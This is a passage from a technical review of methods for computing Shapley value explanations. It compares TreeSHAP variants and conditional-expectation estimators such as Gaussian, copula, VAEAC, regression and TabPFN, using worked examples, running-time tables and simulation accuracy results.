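Readers can easily mistake the path-dependent value function for the true conditional expectation, because Lundberg and colleagues write it as one. In a population consisting of the 100 patients, age group and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.6. Among the 50 patients with high blood pressure, 40 are older, so the true conditional expectation given high blood pressure is $0.8\times40+0.2\times10=34$. The path-dependent version gives 25 because it weights the two age groups equally, even though high blood pressure makes an older patient more likely.

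When only age is known, however, it gives the correct conditional value of 36, because the counts at the blood pressure split come only from older patients, the group we want. The result depends on the order of the splits. If we rebuild the tree to split on blood pressure first while making the same predictions, it gives the correct value when only blood pressure is known, but not when only age is known.

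| Value function | $v$(age) | $v$(pressure) | $\phi$ for age | $\phi$ for pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 30 | 25 | 11 | 6 |
| Conditional | 36 | 34 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Path-dependent, age first | 36 | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| Path-dependent, pressure first | 30 | 34 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

For both trees, the path-dependent values lie outside the range between the marginal and conditional values, even though the method accounts for some of the dependence. With age first, they are 4.5 points from the conditional values for each feature, while the marginal values are 1.5 points away.

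Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that equivalent trees can get different path-dependent explanations, but note that the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is fast. If the features are independent, all three value functions agree and the problem disappears, apart from sampling noise in the counts.

### Running times and later speed-ups

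In the table, $N$ is the number of explained observations and $K$ is the number of background rows. The amounts of computation are orders of magnitude, without constants.

| Algorithm | Value function | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | path-dependent | $NTLD^2$ |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 | path-dependent | $NTLD+TL\,2^DD$ |
| Linear TreeShap | path-dependent | $NTLD$ |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | path-dependent | $NTL$ |
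| TreeSHAP | interventional | $NKTL$ |
| PLTreeSHAP | interventional | $KTL+NT\,3^DD$ |
| WOODELF | interventional | $KTL+NTLD+TL\,3^DD$ |
| WOODELF-HD | interventional | $KTL+NTLD+TL\,2^DD^2$ |

For the path-dependent version, *GPUTreeShap* (2020) keeps the original time complexity but treats each path from root to leaf as a separate job, so a graphics processor can work on many at once. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removes one factor of $D$ from it by rewriting the calculation as polynomial arithmetic, without using more memory. In the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmark on five text-classification ensembles, some as deep as 100, Linear TreeShap was 4 to 20 times faster than TreeSHAP.

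Quadrature-TreeSHAP removes the other factor in practice. It computes a feature's Shapley value as its expected contribution when each other feature is known with probability $q$, averaged over all $q$ from 0 to 1. Owen sampling approximates the same average with random coalitions. For a single leaf, the expected contribution is a polynomial in $q$, so a few well-chosen values of $q$ are enough to compute its average. In the example, age contributes 16 to the leaf with value 40 if blood pressure is unknown and 20 if it is known, so the polynomial is $16+4q$ and its average is 18. Eight values of $q$ give the exact answer for paths with up to 16 distinct features, and in the tests they were accurate to within rounding error on longer paths too.

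On 12 XGBoost ensembles, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on a CPU (median 3.84) and 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeShap on a GPU. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged the CPU version into XGBoost.

"Exact" here means exact apart from rounding, which can matter for deep trees. In the same study, TreeSHAP's values no longer added up to the correct total once trees were deeper than 32. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a similar instability in Linear TreeShap and proposes a stable alternative. Checking the total can prove that there is a rounding problem but can't rule one out, because errors in different features can cancel.

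The interventional version has sped up much more, because the original algorithm's running time grows with the product of $N$ and $K$. In the hand calculation, the 100 background patients produced only four different results. PLTreeSHAP and WOODELF use this kind of repetition to make running time depend on the sum of $N$ and $K$ instead. WOODELF counts how many background rows show each pattern of passes and failures along a path, then does the Shapley calculation once per pattern.

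Nadel and Wettenstein compared running times on network-intrusion data, with 3 million rows to explain, 4.9 million background rows and a model of 100 trees of depth six. They estimate that the original algorithm would need eight years and GPUTreeShap three months. PLTreeSHAP takes 44 minutes, and WOODELF takes 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU.

The number of patterns grows exponentially with depth, so deep trees remain a problem. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the factor $3^D$ to $2^D$ and measured run times on fraud data with 118,108 explained rows and 472,432 background rows.

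| Tree depth | SHAP package | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 hours | 36 hours | 285 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | out of memory | 3 hours |

The times for the SHAP package are extrapolated from ten background rows, and those for PLTreeSHAP and WOODELF at depth 15 are extrapolated from a single tree.

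These gains may not carry over to a typical simulation study, which explains far fewer observations. With 250 explained observations, 100 background rows and trees of depth 12, the original algorithm takes about 25,000 steps per leaf and WOODELF-HD takes about 590,000, ignoring constant factors. Such a study would benefit mainly from being able to use all the training data as background. It would then not have to choose background rows, a choice that made explanations unstable in the experiments of Hwang and colleagues. But Nadel and Wettenstein warn that the SHAP package used only the first 100 rows of any larger background set, so anyone who supplied 5,000 rows would have computed Shapley values relative to the first 100 instead.

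### TreeSHAP against true conditional values

Both versions account for every coalition and use no random draws once the background is fixed, so if the target is conditional, all of their error is distribution error.

Aas and colleagues tested TreeSHAP on boosted trees trained for 50 rounds. With three Gaussian or skewed features, it was only slightly more accurate than ordinary KernelSHAP, which ignores dependence between features. It was less accurate when the three features formed two clusters. With ten Gaussian features, TreeSHAP was slightly more accurate than KernelSHAP at low and medium correlation and less accurate at high correlation. With ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, the MAEs were 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 1.182 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.199 for the best conditional method.

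Aas and colleagues found this surprising because TreeSHAP is supposed to handle dependence better. The example above suggests an explanation. Path-dependent weights use the dependence for some coalitions and ignore it for others, which can move the Shapley values further from the conditional ones than ignoring it for all of them would.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, simulated five Gaussian features with a common correlation of 0.7 and a linear response. They trained the model on 10,000 observations, explained its predictions for 1,000 new ones, and used Monte Carlo draws to compute the true Shapley values. The main text describes the model as a random forest, but the supplement describes a single decision tree.

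Their error measure divides each feature's absolute error by its true value and sums the results over the features. It averaged 3.31 for TreeSHAP, or 66 per cent per feature, and 0.90 for their leaf-based estimator, or 18 per cent per feature. Features with true values near zero can dominate this measure, so the gap in MAE might be different. The success rates for identifying the three highest and three lowest Shapley values were closer, at 86 per cent for TreeSHAP and 94 per cent for the leaf-based estimator. Choosing three of the five features at random would give 60 per cent.

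When Amoukou and colleagues varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99, TreeSHAP did well with independent features and fell behind as dependence increased. They did not test KernelSHAP, so their results don't show whether TreeSHAP was closer to the conditional values than a marginal method would have been. Neither study generated responses with interactions.

### The leaf-based alternative

The most direct way to estimate a conditional expectation from a tree is to take the training observations that share the known feature values and see which leaves they reach. In the example, this gives the correct 34 for high blood pressure. With continuous features, few or no observations match exactly, so Amoukou and colleagues try dividing each feature into ten intervals. With five features, this produces 100,000 cells, ten times the number of training observations in their simulation.

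Their leaf-based estimator relaxes the match. For each leaf that the known values allow, it looks at all training observations that pass the path's splits on the known features, and computes the share that reach the leaf. Let $N(L_\ell)$ be the number of observations in leaf $\ell$ and $N(L_\ell^S)$ the number that pass its splits on the features in $S$. Then

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_\ell u_\ell\,p_\ell}{\sum_\ell p_\ell},\qquad p_\ell=\frac{N(L_\ell)}{N(L_\ell^S)},$$

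where both sums run over the leaves that $x_S^*$ allows. The denominator is necessary because the shares come from different groups of observations and need not sum to one.

When only high blood pressure is known, the leaf for younger patients has a share of $50/100$, because its path does not test blood pressure. The leaf for older patients with high pressure has a share of $40/50$. The estimate is $(10\times0.5+40\times0.8)/1.3=28.5$, closer to the true 34 than the path-dependent 25. The Shapley values become 12.3 and 4.7, so the error for each feature falls from 4.5 to 2.8 points. The remaining bias comes from the broad leaf for younger patients, which covers all levels of blood pressure. Amoukou and colleagues argue that the bias vanishes if the leaves keep shrinking as the training data grow.

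They also propose a faster algorithm that handles each leaf separately and whose running time grows exponentially with tree depth instead of the number of features. The printed version omits the denominator, which depends on all the allowed leaves together. In the example, the omission changes the estimate for high blood pressure from 28.5 to 37 and the Shapley values to 8 and 9. Anyone who tests the method should report which version they used.

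The leaf-based estimator is much slower than TreeSHAP, partly because it goes through the training data for every leaf. Explaining 1,000 observations of the Adult census data took 64 seconds with the leaf-based estimator and 3.3 seconds with TreeSHAP. For a model with 500 features, the times were 65 and 0.1 seconds.

### What a fair comparison requires

Two algorithms for the same tree value function should give the same Shapley values, so the useful comparison is speed. A study should report $N$, $K$, $T$, $L$ and $D$, because which algorithm is faster depends on all of them. It should also check the outputs on small models, as Lundberg and colleagues did when they compared their fast path-dependent algorithm with brute-force enumeration on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

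The two versions of TreeSHAP should not be scored against each other because, as Sarpong and Commey note, they give different attributions whenever features are correlated. In the example, a perfect marginal estimator would have an MAE of 3 if a study used the path-dependent values as the truth. Studies that compare accuracy need to declare a common target in advance. If the target is marginal, the interventional version with the same background serves as the reference and should not be ranked among the competitors. If the target is conditional, both versions can compete with methods that model the dependence, provided the study explains that the TreeSHAP errors result from using a different value function.

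The target Shapley values also depend on the scale of the model's output. Boosted classifiers usually sum their trees' outputs on the log-odds scale and then convert the sum to a probability. TreeSHAP is exact for the sum, but Lundberg and colleagues use an approximation to explain a nonlinear transformation of it, such as the probability. Comparing TreeSHAP values for log-odds with KernelSHAP values for probabilities would therefore capture the difference in scale as well as any estimation error.

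Encoding categorical features can also change the target. Software often replaces a feature with several zero-one indicators, each treated as a separate player. Amoukou and colleagues show that the indicators' Shapley values do not generally sum to the original feature's value, and that the other features' values change too. In a random forest with four categorical census features, treating each feature's indicators as one player instead of summing their values changed the ranking for 10 per cent of 5,000 people. All methods in a comparison should therefore use the same set of players.

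## Methods for estimating conditional expectations

TreeSHAP does not correctly estimate the conditional expectation $v(S)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S^*]$ because it takes its weights from the tree instead of estimating how the features depend on each other. Other methods estimate $v(S)$ from training data and work for any model.

Monte Carlo methods estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, draw $K$ sets of unknown features from it, and average the predictions. Regression methods estimate the conditional expectation $v(S)$ without modelling this distribution, by fitting a least-squares regression of the predictions on the known features. This works because the conditional expectation predicts $f(X)$ with the smallest mean squared error among all functions of the known features.

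One example illustrates most of the methods below. Feature 1 is age and feature 2 is blood pressure, both measured in standard deviations from their means. They are jointly normal with correlation 0.6, the model is $f=x_1^2$, and the patient's blood pressure is 1.5. Given this blood pressure, age has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the true $v(\{2\})$ is $0.9^2+0.8^2=1.45$.

Neither approach is needed for the full coalition or the empty one. Software commonly estimates the empty coalition's value by the average response in the training data. An error of $\varepsilon$ in this estimate changes every Shapley value by $-\varepsilon/d$, so a comparison should use the same estimate for all methods.

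### Reusing rows of the training data

The independence method draws training rows at random and overwrites the known features with $x_S^*$. It requires no fitting, but it estimates the marginal value function instead of the conditional one. In the example, it does not account for blood pressure and returns 1.00, the average of $x_1^2$ over everyone.

Exact matches on the known features are rare in continuous data, so the empirical method of Aas and colleagues accepts similar rows instead:

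1. Compute a distance from the patient to every training row $x_i$, using only the known features:
$$D_S(x^*,x_i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S^*-x_{i,S})^\top\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S^*-x_{i,S})}{|S|}}.$$
This is the Mahalanobis distance divided by $\sqrt{|S|}$.
2. Turn the distance into a weight $\exp(-D_S^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ is a bandwidth.
3. Keep the rows with the largest weights until they make up, say, 95 per cent of the total.
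4. Overwrite the known features in those rows with $x_S^*$ and take the weighted average of the predictions.

The bandwidth $h$ determines how much of the dependence between features the method retains. With unlimited training data and all rows kept, the method returns 1.44 in the example for $h=0.1$, 1.23 for $h=0.5$ and 1.02 for $h=1$. As $h$ grows, the method approaches the independence method.

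A small bandwidth leaves few rows to average over, and the number falls quickly as more features become known. For example, with 1,000 training rows of independent normal features, a patient at the centre of the data, and $h=0.1$, the weighted rows are equivalent to about 140 equally weighted rows when one feature is known, 14 when three are known, and less than one when seven are known. With seven known features, the estimate depends almost entirely on the one or two nearest rows, which may still be far from the patient.

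Aas and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments and proposed combining the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features with a parametric method for larger ones. They chose the limit of three by trial. They also tested an information criterion for choosing the bandwidth $h$. The exact version must be run for every coalition and every explained observation, so they simplified it to choose one bandwidth per coalition size. They also tried a fixed $h=0.1$.

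### Gaussian distributions and copulas

The Gaussian method assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian. With two features, of which only the second is known, it draws the first from a normal distribution with

$$\mathbb E[X_1\mid x_2^*]=\mu_1+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}(x_2^*-\mu_2),\qquad \text{Var}(X_1\mid x_2^*)=\sigma_1^2(1-\rho^2).$$

Suppose age has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, blood pressure has mean 130 and standard deviation 20, and their correlation is 0.6. For a patient with a blood pressure of 160, the Gaussian method draws ages from a normal distribution with mean $50+0.6\times\tfrac{10}{20}\times30=59$ and standard deviation $10\sqrt{1-0.36}=8$. With more features, the method uses the same matrix formulas that give the true values in a Gaussian simulation, but estimates the mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training data.

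In the running example, the Gaussian method is right on average, with a standard error of about 0.11 at $K=250$. It assumes that conditional means are linear in the known values and that the spread of the unknown features never depends on those values. Both assumptions fail badly for clustered data. Suppose that in the two-cluster design of Aas and colleagues, one cluster is centred at 3 and the other at −3 on both feature 1 and feature 3, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.2 inside each cluster. A patient with $x_1=1$ almost certainly belongs to the upper cluster, and the true conditional mean of feature 3 is 2.59. The Gaussian formula gives 0.92, which lies between the clusters, where there are few observations.

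A Gaussian copula drops the assumption about the shape of each feature and keeps the one about how they depend on each other. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert each feature to a normal score, by finding its percentile in the training data and looking up the normal value with the same percentile.
2. Treat the scores as jointly Gaussian and draw the unknown ones given the known ones.
3. Convert each drawn score back to the value at the same percentile of the original feature.

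A blood pressure at the 93rd percentile has a score of 1.5. If the blood pressure and age scores have a correlation of 0.6, the sampled age scores centre on 0.9, which corresponds to the 82nd percentile of age regardless of how age is distributed.

The Gaussian copula can represent skewed features but only a restricted kind of dependence. Olsen and colleagues note that it treats high and low values symmetrically and makes joint extremes rare. It would poorly model incomes and debts that are unrelated in ordinary years but fall sharply together in a crisis. Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the joint distribution from a cascade of two-feature copulas, each with its own form.

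### Two heavier-tailed families

Any other distribution will do if its conditional distributions are easy to sample. Olsen and colleagues added two.

The generalized hyperbolic distribution, which was also used to simulate features, has $d+2$ more parameters than the Gaussian, or 54 instead of 44 at $d=8$. The extra parameters describe skewness and tail heaviness. Unlike in the Gaussian case, the spread of the unknown features depends on the values of the known ones. A patient with extreme known values probably has a large value of the shared random factor $W$, so the method draws the other features from a wider distribution.

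The Burr distribution has only $2d+1$ parameters and is limited to positive features. Each feature has a scale parameter $r_j$ and a shape parameter $b_j$, and all of them share the parameter $\kappa$. Conditioning on $S$ gives another Burr distribution with the same shapes and

$$\tilde\kappa=\kappa+|S|,\qquad \tilde r_j=\frac{r_j}{1+\sum_{k\in S}r_kx_k^{*\,b_k}}.$$

Large known values make $\tilde r_j$ small, which stretches the distribution of the unknown features. With two features, $\kappa=2$ and all other parameters equal to 1, the conditional mean of feature 1 is $(1+x_2^*)/2$, and its conditional standard deviation is proportional to that mean. A single $\kappa$ sets the dependence between every pair of features, and this dependence is always positive. The Burr distribution is therefore a sensible choice for simulating awkward data, but fitting it to real data is risky because some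 pairs of features are usually more dependent than others.

Neither family has simple formulas for estimating its parameters. Olsen and colleagues maximized the likelihood numerically and found that fitting the generalized hyperbolic distribution depended on good starting values.

### Conditional inference trees

Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, proposed a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each coalition they fit a tree with the known features as inputs and all the unknown features together as the response. At each node, the algorithm does the following:

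1. Test whether the known features and the response are independent. If the test does not reject independence at level $\alpha$, stop.
2. Otherwise pick the known feature with the smallest p-value.
3. Choose a split point for that feature, and repeat in the two new nodes.

To explain a prediction for a patient, the method finds the leaf that matches the patient's known values and samples the unknown features from the training rows in that leaf. Ordinary regression trees choose the feature and the split point together, which favours features with many possible split points. The method avoids this bias by using a test to choose the feature before it chooses the split point.

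The level $\alpha$ controls the size of the tree. Redelmeier and colleagues used 0.5, which is high, because a node whose features are independent then still has about an even chance of being split. A smaller $\alpha$ gives fewer and larger leaves, and a tree with no splits is equivalent to the independence method.

Within a leaf, the method treats the known and unknown features as unrelated. If a leaf in the running example covers blood pressures between 1 and 2, every patient in it gets a $v(\{2\})$ of about 1.35, although the true value rises from 1.00 to 2.08 across the leaf. Trees should therefore do worst when features depend strongly and smoothly on each other, because approximating such dependence takes many narrow leaves. Narrow leaves contain few rows, and 250 draws from a leaf of 20 rows give at most 20 different sets of values. The software calls the model once for each distinct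 row and weights the results.

### One autoencoder for all coalitions

The number of trees doubles with every added feature. Olsen, Glad and colleagues replaced the trees with a single neural model in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021). Ivanov and colleagues had developed this model, the variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), in 2019.

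An ordinary variational autoencoder has two networks. An encoder maps an observation to a distribution over a few hidden variables $z$, and a decoder maps $z$ back to a distribution over the features. VAEAC has a second encoder that receives only the known features and a mask marking which ones are unknown. During training, the program hides a random set of features in each observation and maximizes

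$$\mathbb E_{z\sim p_{\text{full}}}\bigl[\log p_{\text{dec}}(x_{\bar S}\mid z,x_S)\bigr]-\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{full}}(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{masked}}(z\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the hidden features. The second penalizes the distance between the two encoders' distributions, so the masked encoder learns to produce plausible $z$ without the hidden features as input. To explain a prediction, the program discards the full encoder, draws $z$ from the masked one, and draws the unknown features from the decoder.

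This design makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough training to learn all the coalitions at once. In their simulations, Olsen and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data and kept the parameters from the pass with the lowest error on a held-out quarter of the observations. With 1,000 observations at $d=8$, that is 150,000 masked examples, or about 590 per coalition if all coalitions are equally likely. Real data required far more passes. For Abalone, a data set of shellfish measurements, they used 10,000 passes for the continuous features alone and 40,000 after adding the animal's sex. If training stops too early, the network generates plausible-looking draws with the wrong dependence. This problem can't be detected from the Shapley values, so a study should report the validation error.

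### Separate regression

The second approach first computes the prediction $f(x_i)$ for each training row. For each coalition, it then fits a regression $g_S$ with the known features as inputs and these predictions, rather than the training outcomes, as the response. It estimates $v(S)$ by $g_S(x_S^*)$. This approach never evaluates the model on artificial combinations of features, so the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs cannot affect the estimate, as it can in Monte Carlo methods that sample from a poor distribution.

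The assumption has moved from the features to the form of $g_S$. Olsen and colleagues compared five forms:

- **Linear regression** fits one coefficient per known feature. In the running example it returns 1.00, as bad as ignoring blood pressure, because $x_1^2$ has no linear relationship with $x_2$.
- **Generalized additive models** fit a smooth curve for each known feature and add them up. Here that is enough, since the true function is $0.36x_2^2+0.64$. They fail when two known features interact.
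- **Projection pursuit regression** can represent interactions through its linear combinations of features, for example $x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$.
- **Random forests** average many trees (500 in the study). They can fit interactions of any kind but approximate smooth functions by steps.
- **Boosted trees** add up many small corrections, here with the CatBoost package, up to 1,000 trees and a depth of 6. They also produce steps.

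When the explained model is linear, linear regression gives exactly the $v(S)$ that the Gaussian method would give with unlimited draws from its fitted distribution. Both predict the unknown features from the known ones using the sample covariances. Linear regression needs no draws, but it shares the Gaussian method's error on clustered data, where it would again put feature 3 at 0.92 instead of 2.59. Even for a linear model, linear regression is therefore adequate only if the conditional means of the features are linear too.

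It is still a useful rule of thumb to give the regression the same form as the explained model, such as trees for a random forest. But $v(S)$ is an average of $f$ over the unknown features, and averaging smooths out steps in $f$. The match should be closest for large coalitions, where few features are unknown.

### Surrogate regression

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition requires many models, and these share no information even though the problems for coalitions such as {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} may be nearly the same. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the R package *shapr*, give these two reasons for fitting a single surrogate model to all coalitions.

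Most regression software expects inputs of a fixed length, but the number of known features varies. To keep the length fixed, unknown features are replaced with zero, and a mask column is added for each feature that contains 1 if the feature is unknown. Without the masks, the surrogate would receive the same input for an unknown blood pressure as for an average one, which is zero in standardized units. With three features, each training observation becomes six rows.

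| Known features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $f(x)$ |
| 2 | 0 | $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $f(x)$ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | $f(x)$ |
| 1, 2 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $f(x)$ |
| 1, 3 | $x_1$ | 0 | $x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | $f(x)$ |
| 2, 3 | 0 | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $f(x)$ |

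All six rows have the same response, because hiding some inputs does not change the prediction. The table has $2d$ input columns and one row for each pair of a training observation and a coalition other than the empty and full ones, which gives $N_{\text{train}}(2^d-2)$ rows. With 1,000 observations, that is 254,000 rows at $d=8$ and 65,534,000 at $d=16$. For the Adult census data, with 30,000 observations and 14 features, the table would have 491 million rows, and the surrogate methods that need it ran out of memory.

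The surrogate must be flexible enough for a feature's effect to vary between coalitions. Suppose $f=x_1$ and three normal features have pairwise correlation 0.6. The correct coefficient on $x_2$ is 0.6 when only feature 2 is known, 0.375 when features 2 and 3 are known, and 0 when features 1 and 2 are known. A linear surrogate has one coefficient for all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two of them. If the features are independent, one coefficient is enough because the correct value is 0 in every case.

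Hiding random features while training a neural network removes the need for the full table. Frye and colleagues, who introduced the idea, marked hidden features with a value that never occurs in the data and used no mask columns. Olsen and colleagues replaced hidden features with zeros and added mask columns. They sampled every coalition with equal probability and trained on each coalition together with its complement.

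### TabPFN

Tabular foundation models removed the need to retrain a neural network for every coalition, which had been too slow. TabPFN, by Hollmann and colleagues, is a transformer trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. It takes a training table, its responses and the rows to predict as one input, and returns the predictions in a single pass. Its parameters stay fixed, and it infers the relationship to apply from the training table, which is called the context. Olsen and Christensen used it to estimate $v(S)$ in several ways.

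The **separate** version gives TabPFN only the columns in $S$, with the model's predictions as responses. Unlike other separate regression methods, it needs no fitting or tuning, but it still has to run the network once for each of the $2^d-2$ coalitions.

The **direct** version supplies the complete table once, marks the unknown features of the explained observations as missing, and relies on TabPFN's built-in handling of missing values. It performed poorly in all of Olsen and Christensen's experiments. Entire columns are missing from the rows TabPFN has to predict, while the context has no gaps, and they suspect that the synthetic training data contained few such cases. A model that accepts missing values also may not average over them correctly. In the running example, a program that filled in the average age would return $f(0)=0$, which is further from 1.45 than the independence method's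 estimate.

The **augmented** version samples $L$ training rows for each coalition, marks the unknown features as missing, and stacks the results into a single context, much like the surrogate table above. TabPFN 2.5 accepts 50,000 rows by default, so $L=50{,}000/(2^d-2)$, which is about 197 rows per coalition at $d=8$ but only three at $d=14$. A variant uses a different context for each coalition size, which raises $L$ to 714 for coalitions of four out of eight features. This variant was more accurate than the single context in most settings, but usually less accurate than the separate version.

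TabPFN's assumptions are hard to state because they come from the synthetic data it was trained on. It seems to favour smooth functions, since it did relatively worse in the experiments when the explained model was a random forest. One tested variant was also trained on real data sets, possibly including some in the benchmark. Olsen and Christensen consider any such overlap a minor risk, because that variant learned to predict the original outcomes, not another model's conditional expectations.

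### A copula estimator with confidence intervals

None of the methods described so far measures its own error. The standard deviations that *shapr* reports include error from coalition sampling but not from the estimated distribution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a feature's importance over the whole population, not for the explanation of one prediction.

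The game behind this measure gives a coalition the worth

$$V(S)=-\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-v(S,X))^2\bigr],$$

which is minus the variation in the predictions that remains when only $S$ is known. The importance $\Psi_j$ is feature $j$'s Shapley value in this game, and the importances add up to the variance of the predictions. For $f=2x_1+x_3$, with a correlation of 0.8 between features 1 and 2 and feature 3 independent of both, they are 2.72, 1.28 and 1.

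The estimator works as follows:

1. Split the data into three folds. For each fold, fit a copula to the other two.
2. For every observation in the fold, draw 30 random orderings of the features. Before and after feature $j$ joins, draw $K=20$ sets of unknown features from the copula.
3. Divide the 20 predictions into two halves with averages $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and estimate the squared error by $(f-\hat v_a)(f-\hat v_b)$.
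4. Average the resulting reductions in squared error over orderings and then over observations. The standard deviation across observations, divided by $\sqrt n$, is the standard error.

The product in step 3 removes a bias. If we squared the error of a single average, integration error would add the variance of the predictions divided by $K$. The same relative error appears at every coalition, so all the importances would be too large by a factor of $1+1/K$, or 5 per cent here. In a test with 500 observations and a true importance of 4, the bias would be about 0.7 standard errors, enough to make a 95 per cent interval miss the true value too often.

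In theory, coverage is correct in large samples if the error in the estimated copula shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Gnasso assumes this rate for flexible vine copulas but does not prove it. The experiments use a Gaussian copula, which meets the condition only if the true copula is Gaussian. A bound on the bias from a misspecified copula grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true copula and the closest one in the chosen family.

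With five independent features, the 95 per cent intervals covered the true importance in 91 to 96 per cent of 100 runs. Coverage could fall below this range when features were dependent, even if the Gaussian copula was correct. At a correlation of 0.6 between the first two features, coverage was 93 per cent for one and 78 per cent for the other, and at 0.9 it was 73 and 68 per cent. More data did not help, because the standard error remained too small. Gnasso recommends using a bootstrap standard error or grouping the features when correlations are about 0.9 or more. The 78 per cent coverage at 0.6, from 60 runs, is too low to be due to chance, so these precautions seem worthwhile at much lower correlations too.

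### Categorical features and reuse

Distances and covariances have no natural meaning for a categorical feature such as occupation, so the empirical and parametric methods need an encoding, usually $L-1$ zero-one indicators for $L$ categories. In the Adult data, this turns 14 features into 96 columns. A Gaussian method may then draw a value such as 0.37 for an indicator, which corresponds to no category. Olsen and colleagues mention alternatives, including learned numerical embeddings, distance measures for mixed data and copulas that accept categories, but did not test them.

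If every feature is categorical, *shapr* offers a simpler method that estimates each conditional probability by counting rows in the training data, then sums the predictions weighted by these probabilities. This method has no integration error, but it again relies on exact matches, so it becomes unreliable when the combination of known feature values is rare.

Monte Carlo and regression methods also differ when a researcher wants to explain several models trained on the same data. Monte Carlo methods estimate the distribution of the features, which does not involve $f$, so the researcher can fit them once and even store the draws. For 250 observations, 250 draws and eight features, the unknown values take up about half a gigabyte. One exception is the empirical method with a bandwidth chosen by the information criterion, which uses the model's predictions. The researcher has to refit regression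 methods for each model because the predictions are their response, and even a change of scale from probabilities to log-odds requires a new fit.

| Method | What it fits | Categorical features | Reuse for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | nothing | yes | yes |
| Empirical | a bandwidth | after encoding | if the bandwidth is fixed |
| Gaussian, copula, generalized hyperbolic, Burr | one distribution | after encoding | yes |
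| Frequency table | one table | categorical only | yes |
| Conditional inference trees | one tree per coalition | yes | yes |
| VAEAC | one set of networks | yes | yes |
| Separate regression | one regression per coalition | yes | no |
| Surrogate regression | one regression | yes | no |
| TabPFN | nothing | yes | rerun with new predictions |
| Copula estimator with intervals | one copula per fold | no | copulas only |

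Whether the independence method can handle categorical features depends on the software. An early version of *shapr* did not accept them, so Olsen and colleagues had to write their own implementation of the method, which samples training rows directly.

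## Accuracy as dependence between features grows

As dependence between features grows, marginal and conditional Shapley values differ more, and methods that model the dependence should gain an advantage over those that ignore it. Three simulation studies have examined how the ranking of methods changes. All three evaluate every coalition, so the methods can differ only in integration error and distribution error.

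### The first systematic test

In simulations with three features, Aas and colleagues explained a linear model and boosted trees fitted to step functions. They tested each model with Gaussian, skewed and clustered features in turn. Every method used at most 1,000 samples per coalition, and the baseline was ordinary KernelSHAP, which ignores dependence.

With the linear model and Gaussian features, ordinary KernelSHAP did well at zero correlation, but every other method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. This threshold may seem low. For $f=x_1+x_2+x_3$ and a common correlation $\rho$, however, the conditional Shapley value of feature 1 exceeds the marginal one by

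$$\frac{\rho(3+2\rho)}{3(1+\rho)}\left(x_1-\frac{x_2+x_3}{2}\right),$$

which has the following average size at different correlations.

| Correlation | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the targets | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the gap is already more than twice the integration error that 1,000 independent draws would produce. The gap narrows again at very high correlations because the three features are almost identical and have equal coefficients, so both targets divide the prediction almost equally. The gap would remain if the coefficients were unequal.

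Among the methods that model dependence, the most accurate one depended on the feature distribution. For Gaussian features, it was generally the Gaussian method. For clustered features, the empirical method was more accurate than the Gaussian and copula methods, especially when the clusters were far apart. For skewed features, the Gaussian and copula methods seemed preferable at the higher skewness settings, although neither method's distributional assumption was correct. These patterns were largely the same for both models.

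No single way of choosing the empirical method's bandwidth was always best. With the linear model, using the information criterion was more accurate than fixing the bandwidth at 0.1 when the features were Gaussian, but less accurate at every setting when they were skewed. The version of the criterion that needs less computation was about as accurate as the exact version.

With ten Gaussian features, the Gaussian method was again generally best. Aas and colleagues give exact figures for ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and the step-function model.

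| Method | MAE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical up to three known features, then copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical up to three known features, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

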